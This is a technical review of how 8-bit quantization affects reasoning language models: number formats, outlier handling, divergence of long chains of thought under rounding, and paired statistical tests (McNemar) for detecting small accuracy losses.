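# Running reasoning models in INT8 and FP8: effects on accuracy, chain of thought and safety behaviour

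## What 8-bit inference changes in a reasoning model

Eight-bit inference means running a trained language model with 8 bits per number instead of the usual 16. Running a model mostly consists of multiplying stored numbers (the weights) by intermediate results (the activations). Most developers release the weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. Halving the bits saves memory and time, but it makes nearly every number in the calculation slightly inaccurate. Both the savings and the errors matter more for reasoning models, because they write much more before they answer.

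Like other language models, a reasoning model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the whole network runs again on the lengthened text. A reasoning model differs in that it is trained to write a chain of thought before it answers, with intermediate steps and corrections in ordinary language. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of making such a model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen team used it to make QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion weights. Distillation trains a model to imitate the output of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, using 800,000 curated samples of its R1 model's output. On competition mathematics problems, these models can write more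 than 10,000 tokens per answer.

That length takes a lot of hardware time because the chip processes the user's prompt in parallel (the prefill phase) but produces the answer one token at a time (the decode phase). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in decoding, the chip fetches the weight matrices from memory for a single new token and uses them once before the next step, so its arithmetic units stand idle. A server can fetch the weights once for a whole batch of users, but it must read a separate key-value cache for each user. This cache stores the two vectors, a key and a value, that each attention layer computes for every token, so that the model can reuse them for every later token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) sets out, and the chip must read all of it again at each step.

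With reasoning models, fewer requests fit into memory at once and the attention calculation slows as the text grows, according to *Gossamer* (2026). *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) says reasoning workloads are pushing the text per request from about a thousand tokens toward 100,000 or even a million. For example, *ReasonAlloc* (2026) measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The model's 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill about 16 GB before the first token. The card could serve four requests at once with outputs of 8,000 tokens. With outputs of 16,000 tokens, it could serve two, at a combined 39.66 tokens per second.

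Storing each weight in one byte would free about 8 GB on that card, and storing each cache entry in one byte would let the same space hold twice as many tokens. Speed tends to improve less than memory use. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran models up to 1.56 times as fast with about half the memory. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) cites throughput gains of around 30% from earlier studies of 8-bit floating point.

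### Number formats and scales

Quantization replaces each number with a nearby one from a smaller set. The software divides the number by a scale, rounds the result to the nearest member of the set, and multiplies back:

x̂ = s · round(x / s), where s = max|x| / Q

Q is the largest value the format can hold, and max|x| is the largest magnitude in the group of numbers that share the scale s. This choice of s maps that magnitude to Q, so nothing in the group overflows. The hardware stores the rounded 8-bit values plus one scale for the group.

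INT8 uses 8-bit integers. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the symmetric form as the most common. Its values run from −127 to 127 in equal steps, so the rounding error for any number, large or tiny, is at most half a step, or 0.4% of the largest absolute value in the group. An asymmetric form adds an offset, called the zero point, so that the steps run from the smallest number in the group to the largest. This wastes fewer values when most of the numbers are on one side of zero.

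FP8, or 8-bit floating point, works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent (the power of two), and the rest hold the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) specified two versions on behalf of the chip companies Nvidia, Arm and Intel. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and they recommend it for weights and activations. E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits, which gives it less precision but a wider range that suits the gradients in training. *NestedFP* (2025) cites several studies in which E4M3 was more accurate for inference. In that setting, "FP8" on its own usually means E4M3.

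Floating-point values are closer together near zero. In the E4M3 format, they are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2 but 32 apart at the top of the range, where the last three values are 384, 416 and 448. The rounding error therefore grows with the size of the number.

| Format | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Worst rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, symmetric | 127 | 1 | 0.4% of the largest number in the group |
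| FP8 E4M3 | 448 | 2⁻⁹, about 0.002 | about 6% of the number itself |
| FP8 E5M2 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁶, about 0.000015 | about 11% of the number itself |

The FP8 percentages hold except for the numbers closest to zero in each format, which are evenly spaced. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, and its rounding error stays below 0.4% of the number. E4M3 is therefore roughly sixteen times coarser than BF16, the format it replaces.

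Scales matter for FP8 too, because the E4M3 format cannot represent numbers above 448. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, compared two implementations on an input of 1,000. One returned 448 and the other returned NaN ("not a number"), and the relevant standard permits both results.

Engineers choose how many numbers share a scale separately from the number format. Per-tensor scaling uses one scale for a whole matrix, which adds little overhead, but the largest entry then sets the scale for all the others. Activations form a matrix with one row per token and one column per channel, where a channel is one of the model's internal features. Per-token scaling gives each row its own scale. Weights usually get per-channel scaling, with one scale for each output channel. Block scaling uses smaller groups. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), DeepSeek's V3 model uses one scale for every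 128 activations in a row and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights. Engineers can fix the activation scales in advance from sample text (static quantization) or have the software compute them from the actual activations as the model runs (dynamic quantization).

### The outlier problem

Suppose the four activations 0.10, −0.42, 1.30 and 60.0 share one scale. In INT8 the scale is 60/127, or 0.472. Dividing 0.10 by it gives 0.21, which rounds to 0, so the value is lost. In E4M3 the scale is 60/448, or 0.134. Dividing 0.10 by it gives 0.747, which rounds to 0.75, and multiplying that by the scale gives 0.1004.

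| Original | 0.10 | −0.42 | 1.30 | 60.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, one scale | 0 | −0.47 | 1.42 | 60.0 |
| E4M3, one scale | 0.100 | −0.435 | 1.34 | 60.0 |

Without the 60.0, INT8 becomes slightly more accurate than E4M3. The INT8 scale falls to 1.30/127, and the other three entries come back as 0.102, −0.420 and 1.30, compared with 0.104, −0.418 and 1.30 in E4M3. INT8 is more precise when the numbers in a group are of similar size, but a single outlier is enough to remove that advantage.

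Dettmers and colleagues found such outliers in every layer of large language models with about 6.7 billion weights or more. A single sequence of text produced about 150,000 of them, all within six feature dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random dimensions. Keeping the outliers but rounding with one INT8 scale per tensor also did damage. It raised the perplexity of a model with 13 billion weights from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than that of a model half its size under the same treatment.

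Xiao and colleagues report that the outliers are about 100 times the size of most activations, which leaves an ordinary channel with two or three usable levels out of 256. They also found that the outliers stay in the same channels for every token, so per-token scaling helps little because every token's row contains them. On OPT-66B, an older language model, average accuracy over four tasks was 69.5% in 16 bits, 33.1% in INT8 with per-tensor activation scales and 32.9% with per-token scales. A separate scale for each activation channel restored accuracy to 69.4%, but only in simulation. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over channels. The hardware can apply a scale shared by all the terms after computing the sum, but per-channel scales would have to be applied inside the sum, which the fast matrix units do not allow.

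Two methods from 2022 avoid this problem. LLM.int8(), by Dettmers and colleagues, splits the multiplication by handling feature dimensions with a value above 6.0 in 16 bits and the remaining 99.9% of values in INT8. Models up to 13 billion weights never had more than seven of these large-valued dimensions. The method returned the 13-billion-weight model's perplexity to 12.45. Its weak point is speed, because accelerators are not well suited to sorting columns during inference.

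SmoothQuant leaves everything in INT8 and moves part of the difficulty into the weights. It divides each activation channel by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, so the product stays the same. The factor for channel j is

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

with α usually at 0.5, which makes the largest activation and the largest weight in a channel equal. In the worked vector, let each entry be the largest in its channel, and let the largest matching weight be 0.6 in all four. The factor for the fourth channel is then 10, and 60.0 shrinks to 6.0. After rounding in INT8 and undoing the factors, the first three entries come back as 0.096, −0.435 and 1.32. The price is that the largest weight in the fourth channel has grown from 0.6 to 6.0. That is usually affordable, since weights start out much more even than activations.

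FP8 needs less of this care. Micikevicius and colleagues quantized a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights, using one scale per activation tensor. Its perplexity was 8.51 in 16 bits, 8.41 in FP8 (E4M3) and 10.29 in INT8. The INT8 version had well-chosen scales but none of the outlier treatment just described (SmoothQuant came out two months later), so the result supports FP8 over plain INT8, but not over INT8 in general.

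Finer scales can make INT8 more precise than FP8. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, calculated when each format is better using the crest factor κ, which is the largest magnitude in a group divided by the group's root-mean-square size. The INT8 step is proportional to κ, and rounding to equal steps leaves an average squared error of one twelfth of the step squared. The ratio of signal to rounding noise is therefore about 52.9 − 20 log₁₀ κ decibels, less a few decibels if the scale must be a power of two. For the FP8 format E4M3, the ratio stays near 32 decibels almost regardless of κ. With power-of-two scales, the two ratios are equal at κ = 7.55, and INT8 is better below that.

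Chen and colleagues then measured crest factors across the weights, activations and gradients of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With one scale per channel, a quarter of the tensors had a κ of 11.97 or more; with blocks of 32 numbers, that threshold fell to 2.96. They conclude that FP8 is better in most cases with coarse scales. However, their median κ for coarse scales is 6.2, which favours INT8, so FP8's advantage seems to come more from the worst tensors, where κ reached 60, than from typical ones. The result is clearer with blocks of 32, where the INT8 version's predictions stayed closer to BF16 than the FP8 version's on all 12 models they tested. Nvidia's Blackwell chips natively support the floating-point version of these blocks, and hardware in general favours floating point, so for now this result matters mainly for the design of future chips.

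### What gets quantized, and how

In a label such as W8A8KV8, the numbers are the bits used for weights (W), activations (A) and the key-value cache (KV), so W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Authors sometimes omit the KV part. Liu and colleagues shorten W8A8KV8 to W8A8 in their abstract, but in other work W8A8 means that the cache stays in 16 bits.

Quantizing only the weights shrinks the model and the amount of data the chip has to fetch. The software expands each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so the arithmetic is no faster. Quantizing the activations as well lets the chip multiply in 8 bits, although it still adds up the products in a wider format, and numerically sensitive steps such as normalization usually stay in 16 bits. Quantizing the key-value cache reduces the memory it takes up, which grows with the chain of thought. Each of the three can introduce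 errors independently, so a result for one does not carry over to the others.

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, describe how engineers combine these choices in practice, with INT8 on Nvidia's Ampere and older chips and FP8 on the later Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations. Their FP8 recipe is plain rounding, with one scale per output channel for weights and a dynamic scale per token for activations, and it needs no sample data. Their INT8 recipe uses the same layout of scales but adds an error-correcting method for the weights. For the 70-billion-parameter model it also adds SmoothQuant, because accuracy dropped noticeably without it. In their speed tests, 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations were cheapest when a server answered requests one at a time, and W8A8 was better when it handled many at once.

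All of this is post-training quantization, which converts a finished model with a few hours of computation and at most a small set of sample texts, called calibration data. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. This requires a training run, and according to *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023), people usually quantize large models after training because of that cost. Some developers now train at low precision from the start.

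Four other post-training methods appear often alongside SmoothQuant. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights column by column, adjusting the remaining weights after each column to cancel as much as possible of the error in the layer's output. AWQ uses the activations to find the roughly 1% of weight channels that matter most, and scales those up before rounding so that they lose less precision. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates activations and weights with a Hadamard matrix, a grid of plus and minus ones, which spreads each outlier over all channels without changing the product. The vector in the worked example would become four numbers with magnitudes between 29 and 31. *FlatQuant* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate transformation for each layer from sample data, instead of applying a ready-made one as QuaRot does.

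The older methods are still in use. *REAL-Q* (2026) describes GPTQ as the basis of the dominant procedure and adopts QuaRot's rotation. Their inventors were mostly aiming at 4 bits or fewer, where plain rounding fails. Rounding to 8 bits causes much less error. Frantar and colleagues already treated plain rounding as good enough for 8-bit weights, and Ashkboos and colleagues reported no loss from 8-bit Llama-2 models when they used it after the rotation.

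### The benchmarks

Most accuracy figures for quantized reasoning models come from five benchmarks. The sizes below are those Liu and colleagues used in their experiments. LiveCodeBench's size depends on the version, so the figure given for it is the number of problems that fits their published percentages.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Weight of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-120 | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 2022 to 2025 | 120 | 0.83 points |
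| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty | 500 | 0.20 points |
| GSM8K | Primary-school arithmetic and algebra in words | 1,319 | 0.08 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 198 | 0.51 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming tasks | 268 | 0.37 points |

The last column matters when differences are small. Many studies use a single year of AIME, which has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The hardest sets need the longest chains of thought, where rounding errors can build up most, but they are also among the smallest. GSM8K is large, but the stronger models already get well over 90% of it right in any 8-bit format, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

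An 8-bit reasoning model may differ from its 16-bit original in how often it answers correctly, how it reasons, and whether it still declines the requests its developers trained it to decline. Its reasoning may change in length or in the kinds of mistakes it contains, because one different token early on can change everything after it. The five benchmarks mainly measure accuracy, and none of them contains a harmful request.

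## How rounding alters a long chain of thought

To choose a token, a language model passes the text through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which a final matrix multiplication turns into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Rounding shifts every score a little, but the text changes only if a different token then has the highest score.

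Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for that. Let z(a) be the score of the leading token, z(b) the score of a rival, and e(a) and e(b) the errors that rounding adds to them. The rival overtakes the leader if

e(b) − e(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The right-hand side is the margin between the two tokens. An error that raises both scores equally doesn't change which token is chosen, and neither does a large error if the margin is larger. Once the choice changes, the new token becomes part of the input to every later step, and the two texts usually stay different after that.

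*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two BF16 runs of the same model on the same question produced identical text up to a certain word. In one run, the probability of the next word was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the other, it was 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the two answers continued with different words. Only the hardware or batch settings differed between the runs.

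### How the error builds up through the layers

Du and colleagues traced the error by running the same models in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 has 10 mantissa bits and BF16 has 7, so FP16 rounds eight times more finely. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 22 layers, the distance between the BF16 and FP16 hidden states grew roughly linearly, from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last. The final multiplication, which produces a score for each of 32,000 tokens, raised the distance to 4.63, an error of about 0.026 per score.

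This error was present for every prompt, including those where the two formats produced identical text. It was slightly smaller where the texts diverged (1.02) than where they matched (1.14). The two groups differed instead in the margin, which was typically 0.039 where the texts diverged and 5.73 where they matched. In 30 of the 59 diverging texts, BF16 gave the two leading tokens the same score. The two leading tokens were nearly always the same in both formats, and only their order differed.

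In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, with 8 to 32 billion weights. They fed each low-precision run the tokens from a run in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 mantissa bits, so that the hidden states stayed comparable. They divided the error in each layer into new rounding, error from earlier layers, and error that attention reads from the key-value cache. The squared error they measured grew exponentially with depth, much faster than in TinyLlama.

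Part of this growth may be harmless, because the hidden state also gets larger from layer to layer. In TinyLlama the absolute error grew more than 400-fold but never exceeded 1.3% of the hidden state's size. Zhu and colleagues also plot the growth of absolute error, so their curve probably overstates how much relative accuracy the model loses.

### Why a 16-bit model disagrees with itself

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the numbers, because the hardware rounds after each addition. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, where values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, the sum rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1.0 again. In FP32 both orders give the same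 result.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum among many parallel threads. The split depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the model, and how many requests the server handles in one batch. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the server. When Du and colleagues held these factors fixed, BF16 produced identical text on every run.

Zhu and colleagues dispute that the order of addition is the main problem. They examined the machine instructions of the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, and found that most of them already add in FP32. The kernels lose precision when they round the finished result to 16 bits. Attention was the only real exception. The two explanations are compatible. Different machines can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes only the last digits of an FP32 sum. But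 that can be enough to push the sum across a rounding boundary, and the 16-bit results then differ by a full step.

### The arithmetic of long answers

Suppose that rounding changes each token with the same small probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a text of T tokens diverges somewhere is then

1 − (1 − p)^T

| Chance of a change per token | 500-token answer | 10,000-token chain of thought |
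|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | over 99.9% |

An error rate that hardly matters for a short answer can affect most long ones. Actual rates are well above 1 in 10,000, even between two 16-bit formats. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on six models with up to 7 billion weights. Between 49% and 100% of answers diverged, even though the researchers stopped each answer at 256 tokens. The 100% figure is not typical, because it comes from a model whose internal values became unstable in FP16. Reasoning models had 1.7 times as many near-ties as ordinary chat models of the same size, and their texts were 10 to 15 percentage points less likely to be identical in both formats.

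However, a constant rate per token does not fit the data. On GSM8K, TinyLlama's answers averaged about 170 tokens, and 41% were identical in the two formats. At the same rate, only about 4% of 606-token answers would be identical, but Du and colleagues found that 44% were identical on 50 MATH-500 problems, where answers averaged that length. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, with 31% identical on GSM8K and 30% on the MATH-500 problems. Near-ties must therefore be unevenly distributed, with some answers containing one early on and others containing none.

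### Twelve runs of the same model

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a model's output varies when the same model runs on different hardware and at different batch sizes. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered the same questions under 12 combinations of GPU type (Nvidia L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The team used greedy decoding throughout and ran every combination in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and chat models up to 2,048.

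The table gives results on AIME'24, the 2024 edition of the competition. "Accuracy" is the standard deviation of the score over the 12 settings, in percentage points. "Length" is the standard deviation of the token count for each question, averaged over the questions.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
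| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

On 30 questions, 9.15 points is fewer than three answers, but it is still about as much variation as chance can normally produce. A model with an even chance on every question, making a fresh attempt under every setting, would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. On the larger MATH-500, the standard deviation of the tested model's accuracy was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Its output length still varied a great deal, by 2,774 tokens in BF16 and 139 in FP32.

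FP16's finer rounding mainly postponed the divergence. On AIME'24, the 12 BF16 answers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first diverged after 46 tokens on average and the FP16 answers after 430, a ninefold difference that is close to the eightfold difference in precision. The answers to every question still diverged in both formats. Accuracy varied less in FP16 for this model but more for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On MATH-500, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied slightly more in FP16 (1.12 points) than in BF16. Once two long answers have diverged, the size of the original error seems to matter little, and the result depends on how often the model solves that question.

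None of these runs used an 8-bit format. They show how much the 16-bit baseline's results vary even without quantization, which is a problem for any comparison that runs each version once. If an 8-bit model scores three points lower than its original on AIME'24, a different batch size could have produced the same gap.

The obvious remedy is to calculate in FP32, but Zhu and colleagues found that this made generation 4.2 to 13.1 times slower. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It kept divergence below 3.4% with 34% less memory than full FP32. Text can therefore be reproducible even with rounded weights, because the rounding happens once and is the same in every run, but the hardware rounds activations again for every new token.

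### Random sampling

Developers usually run reasoning models with random sampling, in which the software uses a random number to pick each token according to its probability. In the example with "know" and "have", rounding moved about 3.1% of the probability from one token to others. That shift was certain to change the word under greedy decoding, but under sampling with the same random number in both runs, it would change the word only about 3% of the time. However, under sampling, rounding can change the word even when one token is far more likely than the rest, which never happens under greedy decoding.

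In the formula for long answers, p becomes roughly the share of probability that rounding moves at each step. Yuan and colleagues found that the leading token's probability on AIME'24 varied by about 0.4 percentage points between settings before their BF16 texts diverged. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a 98% chance of diverging even with identical random numbers.

Two runs with different random numbers diverge at any precision, so it is more useful to compare average accuracy over many runs than individual sampled texts. Yuan and colleagues calculated this average under six settings at a sampling temperature of 0.7. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on AIME'24, the averages had a standard deviation of 1.72 points with 16 runs per question and 0.37 points with 64.

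They attribute this variation largely to limited precision, but their FP32 results cast doubt on that. The variation under FP32 was 1.18 points with 16 runs and 0.74 with 64, and the 64-run figure is higher than BF16's. With 30 questions, chance alone can produce up to 2.3 points of variation with 16 runs and 1.1 with 64, which is enough to explain all four BF16 and FP32 figures.

### Whether errors accumulate over a long chain

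Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate as the model generates tokens until the outputs differ. Little accumulation seems necessary, since in their data the BF16 answers to AIME questions split within the first hundred tokens on average. There is also reason to expect rounding errors to build up less from token to token than from layer to layer, because choosing a token discards the error in its score. If two runs both choose "know", they pass the same token to the next step, even if their scores differed.

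Only the key-value cache carries rounding errors forward. Du and colleagues tested its influence by swapping the caches of the BF16 and FP16 runs just before the first differing token. The BF16 model switched to the FP16 model's choice in 48% of cases, and the FP16 model switched to the BF16 model's choice in 36%. Earlier errors therefore contribute, but in more than half the cases the arithmetic of the current step decided the outcome. The share of identical texts also stayed constant on longer problems, which is further evidence against steady accumulation. However, those answers stopped at 1,024 tokens and came from small chat models, so a chain of 30,000 tokens could behave differently.

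Some newer models replace much of the cache with a fixed-size state that they update at every token, so an error can persist across updates. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that when this state was stored with only 4 bits per number and evenly spaced values, a Kimi model wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME question, close to its limit of 65,536, and answered almost none correctly. This is a 4-bit result for a different kind of memory, so it does not carry over to an 8-bit key-value cache.

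Mistakes in the reasoning itself can also accumulate, and they are easy to confuse with rounding errors. *Through the Valley* (2025) tested this with 400 synthetic arithmetic problems, each with a fixed number of simple steps. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 8,000 long chains of thought, its answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy fell by 30%, with no change in number format. The longer answers gave the model more opportunities to make a mistake and build on it. Its performance gradually recovered with more training data, so length was not the only cause.

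The effect of a mistake on the final answer depends on whether later steps enlarge or correct it. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) separates the error made at each step from an amplification factor, which measures how strongly an early error affects the final result. In its experiments, quantization-aware training increased the error at each step but reduced the amplification by more, and the models performed better overall. This shows that more rounding error per step need not mean a worse answer, although the result does not carry over to post-training quantization.

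### How much 8-bit rounding adds

The only direct 8-bit test in these studies is small. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama on 100 GSM8K questions. With FP8 (E4M3) in every linear layer, 90 of the texts diverged from the BF16 version, compared with 59 between BF16 and FP16. With FP8 only in the final multiplication, 70 diverged, and the median margin at the first changed token was 0.0625, wider than the median of zero between BF16 and FP16.

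The source of the error also changes. Recalculating the final scores in FP32 whenever two tokens were nearly tied raised the number of identical texts from 41 to 63 for BF16 and FP16. With FP8 in all layers, this added only one, because the hidden states were already too far apart. Du and colleagues did not test INT8 or an 8-bit cache, and TinyLlama is far smaller than the models people use for reasoning. Still, if nine in ten short answers diverge, an 8-bit model will almost never reproduce a chain of thought thousands of tokens long.

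Rounding in 16-bit models already changes some final answers, so 8-bit models do not necessarily change many more. Zhu and colleagues put 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions to five models on three types of chip and compared the answers with those of an FP32 run. Between 8.0% and 16.5% of the answers changed in BF16, 3.8% to 6.0% in FP16, and at most 0.01% in FP32. Their own method, HEAL (Hybrid Error Alleviation), which comes close to FP32 precision on 16-bit hardware, changed at most 0.1%.

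Their figures for Qwen3-14B look more gradual than the threshold they describe, below which errors are harmless. From FP16 to HEAL, the typical error in the hidden state fell by a factor of 45 and the number of changed answers by a factor of 55, so the two were roughly proportional. From BF16 to FP16, the error fell by a factor of seven, but the number of changed answers only halved. One likely reason is that most texts have already diverged in BF16, leaving few for a larger error to change. If so, the size of 8-bit rounding errors is a poor guide to how many answers will change.

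### Divergence and degradation

Divergence means that the 8-bit model writes a different text. Degradation means that its texts are worse on average. A standard identity from reinforcement learning connects them:

accuracy (8-bit) − accuracy (16-bit) = E[ Σ_t Σ_v (q_t(v) − p_t(v)) · V_t(v) ]

p_t(v) and q_t(v) are the probabilities that the 16-bit and 8-bit models give to token v at step t. V_t(v) is the chance that the 16-bit model would reach the right answer if it continued from that token. E is the average over the texts that the 8-bit model writes.

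If the model has a 62% chance of solving the problem after "know" and a 60% chance after "have", moving 3.1% of the probability from "know" to "have" lowers its overall chance by 0.06 percentage points. At the next near-tie, rounding may shift probability towards the better token instead. Shifts that are unrelated to the chance of solving the problem tend to cancel, but if rounding consistently takes probability away from the better tokens, even tiny shifts add up over thousands of steps.

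Numerical analysis can estimate the size of q − p but not V, which depends on whether the model detects its mistakes and how many routes lead to the answer. The size of the shifts doesn't give a useful limit on the total loss either. The loss at each step is at most the share of probability that rounding moves. If that share is 0.1%, the limit over 10,000 steps is 1,000 percentage points, but the total loss can't exceed 100.

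In the 16-bit comparisons, the changes mostly cancelled out. Du and colleagues counted flips, which are questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. On 100 GSM8K questions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16, so despite 19 flips it scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. On 164 programming problems, 74% of its programs differed between the formats, but 97.6% of the pairs had the same outcome when run. All four flips favoured FP16, but four is too few to establish a real difference.

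Zhu and colleagues found the same with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. They compared each compressed model with an FP32 run of the same 4-bit weights, so the 16-bit arithmetic caused the changes, not the compression. For one version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 14.5% of answers to medical exam questions changed while accuracy stayed at 72.43%. They read the outputs and found that many of the changed answers, especially at higher precision, came from questions on which the model was already going back and forth between options. Removing nearly all the rounding error with HEAL also left Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MATH-500 unchanged, at the 95.6% it scored in BF16.

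The effects of quantization are less certain to cancel out in this way, because rounded weights change the model in the same way at every step, while a different batch size disturbs the scores in no particular direction. At 3 and 4 bits the effect is often clearly harmful, and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that the versions that lost the most accuracy tended to write the longest chains. At 8 bits the shifts are smaller, and distinguishing a small loss from a 16-bit model's own variation requires paired tests on many questions.

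## Testing whether an 8-bit model is worse

Suppose a 16-bit model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and its 8-bit version answers 580. The 8-bit version may have lost 20 correct answers and gained none, or it may have lost 120 and gained 100. The first case is much stronger evidence that the 8-bit version is worse. If losses and gains were equally likely, 20 changes would all be losses about once in a million times, while 220 changes would include at least 120 losses about one time in ten.

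A useful comparison therefore goes question by question. Let N be the number of questions, b the number that only the 16-bit version gets right (losses) and c the number that only the 8-bit version gets right (gains). The flip rate f is (b + c)/N, and the fall in accuracy is (b − c)/N. If the two versions are equally good, the standard error of that fall is

√(f / N)

The usual formula for the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(2A(1 − A)/N), where A is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. This is too large here because both versions get mostly the same questions right and wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are subtracted question by question. With an accuracy of 50% and a flip rate of 10%, the formula for independent scores overstates the standard error by a factor of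 2.2, enough to hide many real losses.

### The exact McNemar test

The statistician Quinn McNemar described a test for paired proportions in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted it to compressed language models. Their version uses only the flips. If compression does no harm on average, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of getting at least b losses in b + c tosses:

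p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the flips. The test is one-sided because it checks only for losses.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon applied it to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with INT8 weights and activations (W8A8, with the cache still in 16 bits). Of 20,282 questions, 485 were losses and 362 were gains, a flip rate of 4.18%. The net loss of 123 questions lowered accuracy by 0.61 points, from 57.15% to 56.55%. If each of the 847 flips were a fair coin toss, the expected number of losses would be 423.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6. The actual number is 4.2 standard deviations higher, and the exact p-value is 0.0000134.

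If the same two scores were treated as independent, the standard error of their difference would be 0.49 points instead of 0.14. The p-value would be about 0.11, so the loss would look like noise.

Most of the net loss came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with 12,032 questions, where the model lost 300 correct answers and gained 210. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it lost 11 and gained 11. Kübler and colleagues left the mathematics benchmark out of the 70B results because the scoring software misread the answers, so even the 16-bit model scored close to zero.

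### Other 8-bit versions

Kübler and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion weights, on the full set of 25,282 questions. The compressed versions came from the software company Red Hat. A negative loss in the table means the version scored higher than the original run.

| Model | Version | Losses | Gains | Flip rate | Net loss, points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
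| Llama 8B | BF16, same command again | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B | BF16, one GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.40% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | BF16, older A100 GPUs | 327 | 363 | 2.73% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B | FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | FP8, dynamic scales | 964 | 952 | 7.58% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Llama 8B | INT8 W8A8 | 946 | 941 | 7.46% | 0.02 | 0.46 |
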